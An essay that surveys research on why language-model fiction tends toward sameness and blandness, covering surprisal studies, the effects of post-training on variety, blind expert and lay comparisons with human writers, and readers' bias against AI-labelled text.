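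An OpenAI employee known as Roon, who led the company's creative writing project, picked out the narrator's description of itself as "a democracy of ghosts". The phrase appears in Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin* (1957), whose hero dimly believes in "a democracy of ghosts", the souls of the dead looking after the living. People outside OpenAI can't easily tell whether the model had memorised it, but the phrase means something different here. The narrator has just told Mila that grief "becomes part of your skin", and it says this because a hundred thousand voices in its training data agreed on it. The dead therefore decide by majority what the narrator says. Poets have often stolen phrases and often found apt new uses for them, and a reader could call this either one.

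The novelist Jeanette Winterson called the story beautiful and moving in *The Guardian*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "obvious slop". Dini (2025) argued in *Literature Is Not a Vibe* that the story's sentences approach poetry before "collapsing into nonsense", and that the story works as propaganda for OpenAI by presenting a product as a fellow sufferer. A reader named Rohit thought the paragraphs were as good as those in the best books but "unmoored", because in a novel they would have a whole world around them.

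### One good story or a thousand similar ones

These readers all judged a single text. Dini, a former lecturer in English and creative writing, then gave Altman's prompt to ChatGPT-4o ten times. In one story, a woman asks a language model to impersonate her dead lover. In another, a computational linguist builds a model to mimic her dead wife, and in a third, a "computational grief theorist" trains one to speak in her dead son's voice. When Dini demanded something "REALLY DIFFERENT", she got a story about a language model trying to write a story about grief.

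Other companies' models wrote similar stories. In 2025, a writer for the AI company Scale tried the prompt on more than a dozen of them, including models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Blinking cursors, dim or empty rooms, fingers on keyboards and some sort of humming kept appearing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about a bereaved woman called Anya and an AI companion called Echo. The name Anya also appeared often in the other samples.

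The prompt accounts for part of this repetition. Anyone asked for metafiction about AI and grief might think of a machine that imitates the dead. Neither Dini nor Scale gave the prompt to ten people for comparison. Human authors repeat themselves too. For example, all six of Jane Austen's finished novels end with the heroine's marriage.

Greatness is a quality of individual works. If a model wrote 999 forgettable novels and one as good as *The Great Gatsby*, readers would have gained a great novel and could ignore the rest. A score for variety across a model's texts therefore can't establish whether any of them is great.

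Sameness still matters for greatness because it affects how original a story is. Someone who reads only Altman's story may think its idea of a machine that mourns by imitation is original. After reading Dini's ten stories, they may see the idea as more like the usual response to the prompt, with only a handful of sentences still distinctive.

Less variation among drafts could also make a great text harder to find. Suppose the quality of a writer's drafts follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 1,000 drafts will then be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the typical one. If a second writer's drafts are equally good on average but vary half as much, the best of 1,000 will be only about 1.6 of the first writer's standard deviations above the typical draft. The first writer could expect to match that with twelve drafts.

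The studies of variety measured how much stories differ in content, and nobody knows how closely that tracks differences in quality. A model could write the same plot a thousand times and tell it superbly in only one version. Someone would have to read all thousand to find that version, and might no longer be able to recognise it after reading so many.

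## Whether the blandness comes from prediction or from later training

Critics usually blame this sameness on either next-token prediction or post-training. Chiang, for example, blames prediction when he describes a model averaging other writers' choices. Others think prediction produces a model that can write well, and post-training then makes its writing dull.

The essayist Gwern Branwen holds the second view. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, he argues that writers who try ChatGPT mistake the effects of preference training for the limits of language models. He thinks the fiction he generated with GPT-3 in 2020 still reads well, even though GPT-4 was far better at programming. He adds that a dull story from a chatbot sets only a lower bound on the model's ability, because "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

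But a lower bound doesn't show whether the underlying model is better than the chatbot, or by how much. To find out, researchers compare the same model before and after post-training. They mostly use open models, such as the Olmo family from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases a copy of its models after each stage of training.

### How surprising a New Yorker story is

The broadest comparison is Sui (2026), *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. It covers 28 open models and two collections of human stories. One contains the short stories *The New Yorker* published from 2010 to 2019, and the other, Tell Me a Story, comes from writing workshops.

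Sui gave a model the beginning of a story and had it write as many tokens as the author's next sentence contained. Sui then measured the average surprisal of the model's words and the author's, using the same model's probabilities for both. Sui added the author's sentence to the context and repeated the test for the next one. Sui sampled at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, so cautious sampling settings can't explain the results.

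Every model found the author's words more surprising than its own. The median ratio ranged from 2.03 to 3.9, depending on the model and the collection. These are some of the ratios for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Model | Weights | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | – |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | – |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
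| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | – |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

Post-training widened the gap in most families, which supports Branwen's view. It made almost no difference to Llama and Mistral, so the widening isn't inevitable. Yet every base model in the table already had a ratio above 2, and post-training can't have caused that.

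### Why the base models' gap is not the fault of prediction

The gap in the base models may look like proof that prediction makes prose predictable. In fact, a perfect predictor would have no gap.

Suppose at some point in a story, authors choose one of four words, each equally often. A perfect predictor gives each word a probability of 25%, so whichever word an author chooses has a surprisal of 2 bits. Words generated by the predictor also have a surprisal of 2 bits, so the ratio between the two surprisals is 1.

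Now suppose a model is overconfident, and gives one of the four words a probability of 70% and the other three 10% each. It usually picks the 70% word, so its own words average only 1.4 bits. The authors still use all four words equally, and their choices average 2.6 bits. The ratio is 1.9, close to those of the base models. If the probability of the most likely word rises to 85% and the others fall to 5% each, the ratio becomes 3.9, the same as for the instruction-tuned Gemma.

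More generally,

average surprisal of human text = the unpredictability of the human text + a penalty for the model's wrong probabilities

If a model predicted perfectly, the penalty would be zero and the model's own text would be exactly as unpredictable as the human text. The gap therefore shows that these models predict literary fiction imperfectly, possibly because it makes up a small share of their training data. Better prediction would close the gap, whereas Chiang's argument implies that it would remain.

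The exact ratios are uncertain. Sui's software gave accurate probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens. When an author's word fell outside those 20, Sui assigned it about one-seventh the probability of the least likely token on the list. This overstates how surprising the 21st most likely word is and understates how surprising a very unlikely word is. Some of the models may also have seen the *New Yorker* stories in training, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

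The gap also appears outside fiction. When Sui tested eight instruction-tuned models, the ratio was 3.07 for essays, 3.31 for news and 3.11 for creative writing. Fiction stood out on another measure, how much the preceding text helps to predict the next sentence. It helped more with the models' sentences than with human writers' sentences, and this difference was about a quarter larger for fiction than for essays or news. The models seem to stay closer to what the story so far would lead a reader to expect.

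It is harder to show that more surprising writing is better. Sui writes in the abstract that the gap "strongly correlates" with quality, but the correlations between surprisal and quality were only 0.07 for human writers' sentences and 0.11 for the models', where 1 is a perfect correlation. The quality scores also came from software trained on experts' preferences, not from readers.

### One model at four stages

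Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared versions of an Olmo model with 32 billion weights, from the base model through instruction tuning, preference training and training with checkable rewards. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway through and had each version continue them. Software then labelled the emotion in each sentence and measured differences in style and topic.

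| Continuations of *New Yorker* stories | Human | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Unevenness of the jumps between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |

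The base model's continuations were melodramatic rather than bland, and their style varied six times as much as the human authors'. Post-training toned down the writing so much that it became bland.

Li and colleagues write that the emotions in the final model's stories were further from human levels than those in the base model's. But by their own figures, measured in percentage points, the final model was closer on conflict and surprise and equally far away on neutral sentences. Their case is stronger on style, where the final model was about twice as far from the human stories as the base model. They also had the models continue stories from writing workshops and from a free self-publishing site. The human stories in *The New Yorker* differed sharply in style from those in the other two collections, but the final model wrote in nearly the same style for all three.

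These results are compatible with Sui's, in which base models were too predictable, because the two studies measured different things. A base model can drift from a *New Yorker* story into the style of a thriller or a forum post, and then choose words that are fairly predictable for that style.

Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the final model's stories felt flat, and they make no claim about quality. They gave the base model only the story but told the later versions to continue it, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the first change.

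### More alike, but better

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured quality as well as variety. They generated 16 stories for each prompt with versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights. The base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and after post-training the figure fell to 2.6.

However, another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated the post-trained models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini is itself a post-trained assistant and may be biased toward stories like theirs, but that bias is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. Much of a base model's variety probably consists of stories that drift off topic or become incoherent.

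This weakens Branwen's argument. A base model can write a story in more ways than the assistant can, and some of them may be better than anything the assistant produces. But someone still has to find them, and the average attempt is worse. Nathan Lambert, who helps to train the Olmo models, makes a similar point in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. He thinks base models show that language models can produce great writing, but that they are far from reliable.

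Karouzos and colleagues also looked at which stage of post-training removes the variety. They compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same three stages with different data. The reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. It lost 62% of the base model's variety during instruction tuning, averaged over 15 tasks, and little more after that. The ordinary version, which learned from more varied examples, lost 38% during instruction tuning and another 23% during preference training.

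Instruction tuning still uses next-token prediction, so the reasoning version became narrow by learning to predict narrow text. Neither explanation fits this narrowing neatly, because it happened in post-training but came from prediction.

Other researchers have found different patterns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that instruction tuning preserved variety while preference training reduced it. Shypula and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) that preference training makes sentence structure less varied but preserves variety of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found almost the reverse, with stories that used more varied wording to express more similar content. The models, data and measures all differed, so there may be no general answer to which training stage reduces variety most.

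### How ratings make a model repeat itself

Preference training can narrow a model's writing even when nobody intends it to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain one way this happens in *Verbalized Sampling*.

The process starts with the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If two responses are equally good, raters will therefore tend to prefer the more conventional one. The reward model learns this preference along with the sensible ones. Its score for a response is then roughly

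score = true quality + α × log(probability of the response under the base model)

where α measures how strongly raters favour familiar text.

Training then pushes the language model towards high scores, while a second setting, β, controls how strongly it has to stay close to the base model. The new probability of each response is proportional to

(probability under the base model)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

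Any preference for familiar text makes γ greater than 1. Suppose five story premises are equally good. The second column shows the probability that the base model uses each one, and the columns to its right show the probabilities after training.

| Premise | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| B | 25% | 28% | 14% |
| C | 20% | 18% | 1.5% |
| D | 15% | 10% | 0.1% |
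| E | 10% | 4% | under 0.01% |

No rater dislikes premise E, but with γ at 10 the model almost never uses it. This has the same effect as a low temperature, except that it applies to whole stories and is built into the weights. A weak preference among raters can have a large effect if β is small.

To test whether raters have this bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of a bias in ordinary questions and answers, although a familiar explanation may sometimes really be more helpful. The test didn't measure how strong the bias is when people rate stories.

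Working conditions may add to the blandness. Lambert points out that the people who create training data are often paid per item, which gives them a reason not to spend long on complex writing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that the usual training methods magnify subtle quirks in the rating data.

Even unbiased raters wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because the reward model scores each response separately and doesn't reward a story for differing from the others. If premise A scores 8.1 and the others score 8.0, a model gets the highest average by always choosing A. Only the penalty for moving away from the base model discourages this.

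### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found an example of such amplification. They collected 20,000 stories from four models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including *Elias*, *lighthouse* and *clockmaker*, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half the stories had a lighthouse. More than half of those by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

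The researchers then searched for the source in Olmo 3's training data, which is public. The name Elias appeared 2.7 times per million words in a collection of contemporary novels, 53 times per million in the stories used for Olmo's post-training, and 2,428 times per million in the four models' stories. Only about 4% of the post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3% in the data for instruction tuning, 8% for preference training and 11% for the final stage.

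A model that only imitated its training data would not write about lighthouses this often, unless very short prompts called for them. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but haven't tested, that models learn in training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which appear in many of the other stories, and that lighthouse keepers are a safe alternative.

### What a higher temperature does

If post-training acts like a low temperature, one possible remedy is to raise the temperature. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried this in their 2024 paper *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They gave Llama 2 Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six readers, most with little experience of writing stories, compared the results with the story the model wrote when it always chose the most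 likely token.

Each one-unit increase in temperature made the stories slightly more novel, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less coherent, by about 0.2 points. Peeperkorn and colleagues also used software to compare 100 stories from each temperature, and found that the range of content was much the same at higher and lower temperatures. Raising the temperature mainly made the rarer stories appear sooner.

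The model is now several generations old, but the problem is general. Suppose a post-trained model gives "Elias" a 99% chance of being the keeper's name, and another name 1%. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall from 99:1 to about 10:1, so the model still writes "Elias" ten times out of eleven. Temperature affects the whole text in the same way, so if the correct word in a common idiom also had a 99% chance, and a wrong word 1%, the model would get the idiom wrong one time in eleven. At this temperature, it would make mistakes in every paragraph while still naming most keepers Elias.

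### Getting the variety back

A different prompt can work better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." This can help because a typical list of five contains five different jokes, even if the model would give the same most typical joke each time it was asked for one.

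In creative writing, this method produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety and raised people's ratings by 25.7%. More capable models benefited more.

However, the probabilities may not be what matters. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking a model for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them within 100 answers when asked for all of them, and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

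Either way, these experiments show that post-trained models can still produce many of the answers they rarely give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly concludes that a model may be able to describe a range of answers correctly, yet give almost the same answer every time it is asked for just one. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that a loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training has finished. But they tested this by stopping a model from reasoning before it answered, and didn't try asking for a list.

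Other researchers have changed the training. Li and colleagues describe one method that chooses rare but good responses as the preferred examples in preference training, and another that gives extra weight to responses that differ from the rest. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that users can steer it towards varied answers. It tested further training mainly in mathematics and programming, where varied attempts help a model find better solutions. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special tokens to set which of several kinds of answer a model produces, and rewards both quality and variety.

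Skipping most of post-training also preserves variety, but it doesn't improve the stories. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning or preference training. On story prompts, these models kept nearly all the base model's variety, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

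More training on next-token prediction isn't guaranteed to fix blandness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fitted 10,000 small models to samples of an artificial language and compared the variety of their outputs with that of the language itself. Models that started with their probabilities concentrated on the most common sequences could still repeat themselves too often after being trained to predict a moderate amount of data. An assistant fine-tuned on a modest collection of good fiction might have the same problem.

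### Has anyone paid for good writing?

If the methods exist, companies may have had little reason to use them. Lambert's explanation is largely economic. Developers balance style against helpfulness, clarity, honesty and much else, and good prose is harder to measure than most of these. Most people want information from a chatbot quickly, and good writing often takes longer to read. He expects a great writing model to need a strong personality and a new kind of post-training from start to finish. He says no company will sacrifice performance in mathematics and coding for slightly better prose.

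His main example is GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that had only light post-training by most accounts and wrote slightly better prose. OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was too slow and expensive to run, so its withdrawal doesn't show that a cheaper model with similar prose would fail.

Read Max takes up Lambert's argument and says that "we've never really tried to make an L.L.M. that's great at writing." It compares chatbots to the magazine industry, which produced a lot of smooth, knowing copy for its front pages because it was quick to write and easy to read. The industry also produced Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, but such work was a by-product that the business didn't depend on.

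The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers, engineers, authors and data workers for an essay in *The Atlantic*. She agrees in her own summary of the essay, *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (Sun, 2026), that good writing isn't a business priority. She also found evidence of careless training. One person hired as a "Writing Evaluator" had to judge tone by counting exclamation marks and grade fan fiction on its "factuality".

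The claim that nobody has tried is too strong, though. OpenAI had a creative writing project, and Altman said the story about grief came from a new model that was good at creative writing. The company's training summary for GPT-6 Astra also lists commissioned examples of professional work, but doesn't show how much of it was fiction. Lambert himself thinks the Chinese company Moonshot put careful work into how its Kimi K2 models write.

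Companies have paid to improve the writing of general assistants, but there is no sign that any leading company has built a model only for literature and accepted worse results at everything else. This spending does not seem to have made executives confident. According to Sun, Altman guessed in an interview that even GPT-7 might only write the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem".

### Checking a proof and judging a story

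Even with more money, the reward for a story would depend on somebody's taste, whereas software can check a mathematical proof.

This also makes a loss of variety harder to assess. In their tests on short programs, Karouzos and colleagues could separate correct answers from wrong ones. On one set of problems, more than 90% of the lost variety came from eliminating wrong answers, which is what training is supposed to do. To do the same calculation for stories, someone would first have to decide which ones should be eliminated.

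Sun thinks measuring quality may be the easiest problem to solve. She cites a 2023 study by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, in which literary agents, writing teachers and graduate students of writing developed 14 criteria for short stories. One was whether the story had turns that were "both surprising and appropriate". In a blind test, experts using the criteria largely agreed with one another, even about originality and characterization. Developers could in principle train a model on these expert judgements instead of on ratings based on details such as the number of exclamation marks.

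But experts can agree that a story meets a criterion and still disagree about which story is best. Suppose half of a group of expert readers give a strange, difficult story 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3. Its average of 6 will lose to a competent story that everyone gives 7, even though half the readers prefer the strange one. A reward model trained on the averages would steer a language model away from stories like the strange one, and hiring better readers wouldn't change that unless the developers also stopped averaging their scores.

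Developers could instead train separate reward models for readers with different tastes, or train on one editor's judgements. The resulting models would displease more people, which is a problem for an assistant with a billion users, but novels often divide readers. When *Moby-Dick* came out, some reviewers admired it and others thought it was absurd.

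## Blind comparisons of human and model writing

Readers who disagree about a text can still provide evidence of its quality, especially if they don't know who wrote it. Since 2023, researchers have asked trained writers and ordinary readers to judge human- and machine-written texts blind, and the two groups have often disagreed. In one large experiment, fine-tuning the model on an author's books reversed the trained writers' preference.

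### Stories, poems and a coached novel

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) produced the 14 criteria for short stories that Sun cites. The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, reduced each plot to one sentence, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 write stories from it. Ten experts, including writing teachers and literary agents, then judged whether each story met each criterion, without knowing where it came from. These are the percentages of "yes" answers:

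| Criterion | *The New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative pacing | 94 | 61 | 53 | 8 |
| Originality of thought | 92 | 19 | 44 | 3 |
| Originality of form | 64 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Rhetorical complexity | 89 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Average of all 14 | 85 | 30 | 28 | 9 |

The professional stories therefore passed about three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories. When the experts ranked the four versions of each plot, they put the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time. The comparison favored the professionals, though, because the magazine's editors had chosen their stories from a great many submissions, and the models had only one sentence to work from. The models also wrote too little, so the researchers had them expand their stories repeatedly, which may have padded them.

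Guillermo Marco and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with an established Argentine novelist, Patricio Pron. Each came up with 30 titles and wrote a short story for all 60. Critics and literary scholars scored Pron's stories much higher.

*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024) found that lay readers, by contrast, were more likely to take a ChatGPT poem for human work than a famous poet's, over 16,340 judgements. They also rated ChatGPT's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. The researchers suggest that non-experts found the AI poems easier to understand, and mistook the complexity of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

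The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Both sides could be right, because readers can get everything from a banal poem on a first reading, which gives it an advantage in a rating exercise. A reader new to Donne's comparison of two lovers to a pair of compasses may need several readings to see why he uses it.

In most of these tests the model received little guidance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Creativity from a Literary Perspective*, Shanahan and Clarke (2023) instead coached GPT-4 on an imaginary novel about Effie, a sixteenth-century Englishwoman who falls asleep in a cupboard and wakes in the twenty-first century. The user criticized the drafts, suggested images such as a newborn lamb, and recommended Henry James and Virginia Woolf as examples to follow.

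Shanahan, a computer scientist, and Clarke, a literary scholar, admired how consistently GPT-4 kept to what the character Effie could know. She sees telephones, for example, as "glowing rectangles". But when the user told the model to avoid clichés, it wrote about the "last embers of the day" and "destiny's hand". At a temperature of 1.4, it produced "gaps curtiding walls". Shanahan and Clarke judge its invented words more generously than many readers would. They conclude that more sophisticated prompting brings more sophisticated results. This is plausible, but their test wasn't blind, and some of the images they judged had come from the user.

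### Twenty-eight writers against three models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) gave the models much more help. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. Three writers imitated each author, earning $75 an excerpt and working without a deadline.

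The writers and the models received the same 20 passages by the author, description of the author's style, and detailed summary of another passage. They had to write their own version of that passage in 200 to 450 words. For Ottessa Moshfegh, the summary described a woman who records the news on September 11 and takes a strange comfort in rewatching it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

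The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarize every passage. They then trained that author's version to turn the summaries back into the author's own words. The training data did not include the passage that the model would have to write in the test.

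The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work, and 131 college-educated people served as lay judges. Every pair contained one human text and one AI text, and the judges didn't know which was which. For quality, they simply chose the better-written text. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the text that was closer to it. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority in each group decided the winner. The AI text won this share of the pairs:

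| | Expert judges | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 17% | 56% |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 62% | 69% |
| Style, prompted models | 28% | 47% |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 81% | 80% |

Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI text in 62.2% after the models were fine-tuned. The change was larger for GPT-4o alone, whose text experts preferred for quality in only 12% of comparisons before fine-tuning.

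Lay readers preferred the AI text for quality in 56% of 150 pairs even before fine-tuning, but a margin that small could be chance. A larger group of readers gave a conclusive result.

### One experiment in two papers

Those readers appear in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. This companion paper adds no independent evidence about expert taste, because it uses the same 28 writers and the same numbers of pairs, and its figures for agreement among the experts match.

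The paper adds a panel of 516 lay readers, with about 20 judging each pair. They chose the prompted models' writing between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. The paper also counts individual votes instead of majorities. By that measure, experts chose the fine-tuned text for quality 58% of the time and lay readers 70%. The margin of error for the experts extends almost to 50%.

The fine-tuned models beat the writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. But that result pools all the readers' votes, and lay people cast seven of every eight, so it is weak evidence of which imitations the experts liked.

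The researchers also ran the excerpts through Pangram, an AI detector, which flagged 97% of the prompted texts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted texts, the experts liked excerpts less the more machine-like Pangram rated them. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of that relationship, and three measured features of style together accounted for about 25%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

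Other lay readers have also preferred AI writing, but less strongly. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a blind quiz that *The New York Times* published in March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

### What the judges liked

Every judge had to explain each choice. Lay readers often praised a text for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is famous for long sentences. Experts wrote more, quoted more, and paid attention to the narrator's point of view and to whether an image was specific. Two of them independently criticized the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

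The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay judges did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement on quality was 0.41 for the prompted texts and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. Agreement among the 131 lay judges was between 0.07 and 0.22. The lay judges therefore disagreed a great deal about individual excerpts, even when a majority favored the AI text.

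One pair imitates a passage from Marilynne Robinson's *Housekeeping* in which the narrator sits outdoors, missing her aunt Sylvie. The human version is chatty, with remarks like "I don't know how to put it." The fine-tuned model's is more biblical. One expert preferred the model's version for its rhythm, quoting a sentence that starts "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking". Its cadence is much closer to Robinson's.

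Robinson's passage is better than either. She writes, "To crave and to have are as like as a thing and its shadow." The model's version is "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." Robinson's comparison links craving and having but keeps them distinct, because nobody can eat the shadow of a berry. The model's version loses that distinction, and "really" makes it sound like an opinion in conversation.

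Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the originals out of the comparison because judges might have recognized them or found them online, so no judge had to choose between the model and Robinson. Their result means that a model can imitate a great author better than a talented graduate student can, at least for a page, but not that it writes as well as the author.

### Telling the writers

A few weeks later, 21 of the 28 writers agreed to be interviewed. Before the interview, each received 15 pairs of excerpts. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI text to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI text to a colleague's.

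Many were upset. One called it "deeply distressing", and another wondered, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" Some reconsidered how they had judged the writing. One said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that she had passed over more unusual work. Another had often heard that AI writing is full of clichés, but now saw "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony".

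Several decided that the value of writing lies outside the finished text. One called it "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a person gives up by letting a machine do it. This may be true, but that is a benefit to the writer, and it gives a reader no particular reason to choose one novel over another.

The interviews probably exaggerate the writers' loss of confidence. The writers received 15 pairs, drawn from both the prompted and the fine-tuned excerpts, and in every pair somebody had preferred the AI text. They didn't receive a comparable set of the many pairs in which experts had chosen the human work.

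### How far the result reaches

The task favoured the fine-tuned models. They had practised this exact exercise, turning a summary into a passage by the author, thousands of times, while novelists almost never work that way. Fine-tuning also used, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the prompt contained. The writers, however, could choose whom to imitate and had presumably already read some of the authors.

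The summaries also contained much of the invention. Both versions of the *Housekeeping* passage include a berry, a statue of a woman and Lot's wife because Robinson had put them in the original, so the judges were comparing sentences and voice. An author also has to decide what should happen and why it matters, and the originality of a great book often lies in those decisions.

A 450-word passage is long enough to test prose but too short to test plot or character development. A model that couldn't write a good page would have little hope of writing a good novel. But a voice that is impressive for a page may become tiresome over 300 pages, and the critics of R1's eyeball kicks tired of them much sooner.

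The human writers were good but not great. Several have since won fellowships or book contracts, but nearly all were aged 25 to 35 and still developing their own voices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that such writers may not be especially good at imitating others, and that people don't necessarily do their best work for a fee.

Another problem is that the same people were both writers and judges. They had similar training, and one of them compared the sameness of AI prose to the sameness that writing programmes encourage. Critics, editors or older novelists might have chosen differently. The judges had no obvious reason to favour the machine, though as competitors they might have been hard on one another's work.

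Finally, the 90 fine-tuned pairs contain only 30 AI excerpts, because each was paired with three human excerpts. A few unusually good or bad AI excerpts could have moved the result by several percentage points. That is too little to explain the reversal, but experts may find the fine-tuned text about equal to the human text rather than better.

### Better prose through more prediction

In this experiment, further training in next-token prediction improved the prose. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict one author's words, and the resulting models still wrote one token at a time. Experts who had rejected most of the original model's work preferred the fine-tuned models' writing. This is evidence against arguments like Chiang's, which imply that next-token prediction makes prose average.

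Fine-tuning changed the text that the model was predicting. A model fine-tuned on Robinson's novels predicts a much narrower range of text than a general assistant does. Writing that is typical of those novels is unusual in prose as a whole, so a model that predicts it well produces unusual writing.

The result also fits the view that post-training causes much of the dullness, because further training removed some of the assistant's habits. It doesn't prove that view, because fine-tuning also taught the models an author's style and the format of the task, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A useful control would fine-tune the same model on competent but undistinguished fiction. If experts liked that model's work nearly as much, losing the assistant's habits would matter more than learning from a great author.

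The models did no better for authors with large bodies of work than for authors with small ones, which tends to support this. A few books may be enough to learn a style, or the models may mainly have needed to stop writing like an assistant, which takes less text to learn.

None of this addresses Chiang's other complaint, that a model which mimics one writer produces derivative work. The experiment was designed to elicit and reward derivative work, and it included no attempt to train a model whose voice was both good and new.

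### What a label does

Readers judge a text differently if they believe a machine wrote it. In a second experiment, Porter and Machery had 696 people rate poems. According to a press release from Nature Asia, those who believed the poems came from AI rated them lower on 13 qualities, regardless of who wrote them. Readers who had no information about the authors preferred the AI poems.

Between March 2023 and June 2024, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people to test how an AI label affects ratings of creative writing. They kept the text the same and changed only what readers believed about its author. The label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the Ross School of Business's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

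Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, lists the researchers' attempts to remove the penalty, which included stories about robots and aliens, articles praising AI's abilities, and a program with a human name. None worked reliably. Readers were just as harsh when they believed a person had used AI as a tool. The best explanation the researchers found was that people considered the labelled texts less authentic. Raj points out that the experiments don't measure how good AI writing is, because the texts never changed.

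Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, compared people's reactions to labels with those of language models. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of these styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose whether Queneau's version, in English translation, or GPT-4's matched each style better. This is how often they chose GPT-4's:

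| What the judges saw | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55% | 49% |
| Correct labels | 48% | 30% |
| Swapped labels | 62% | 64% |

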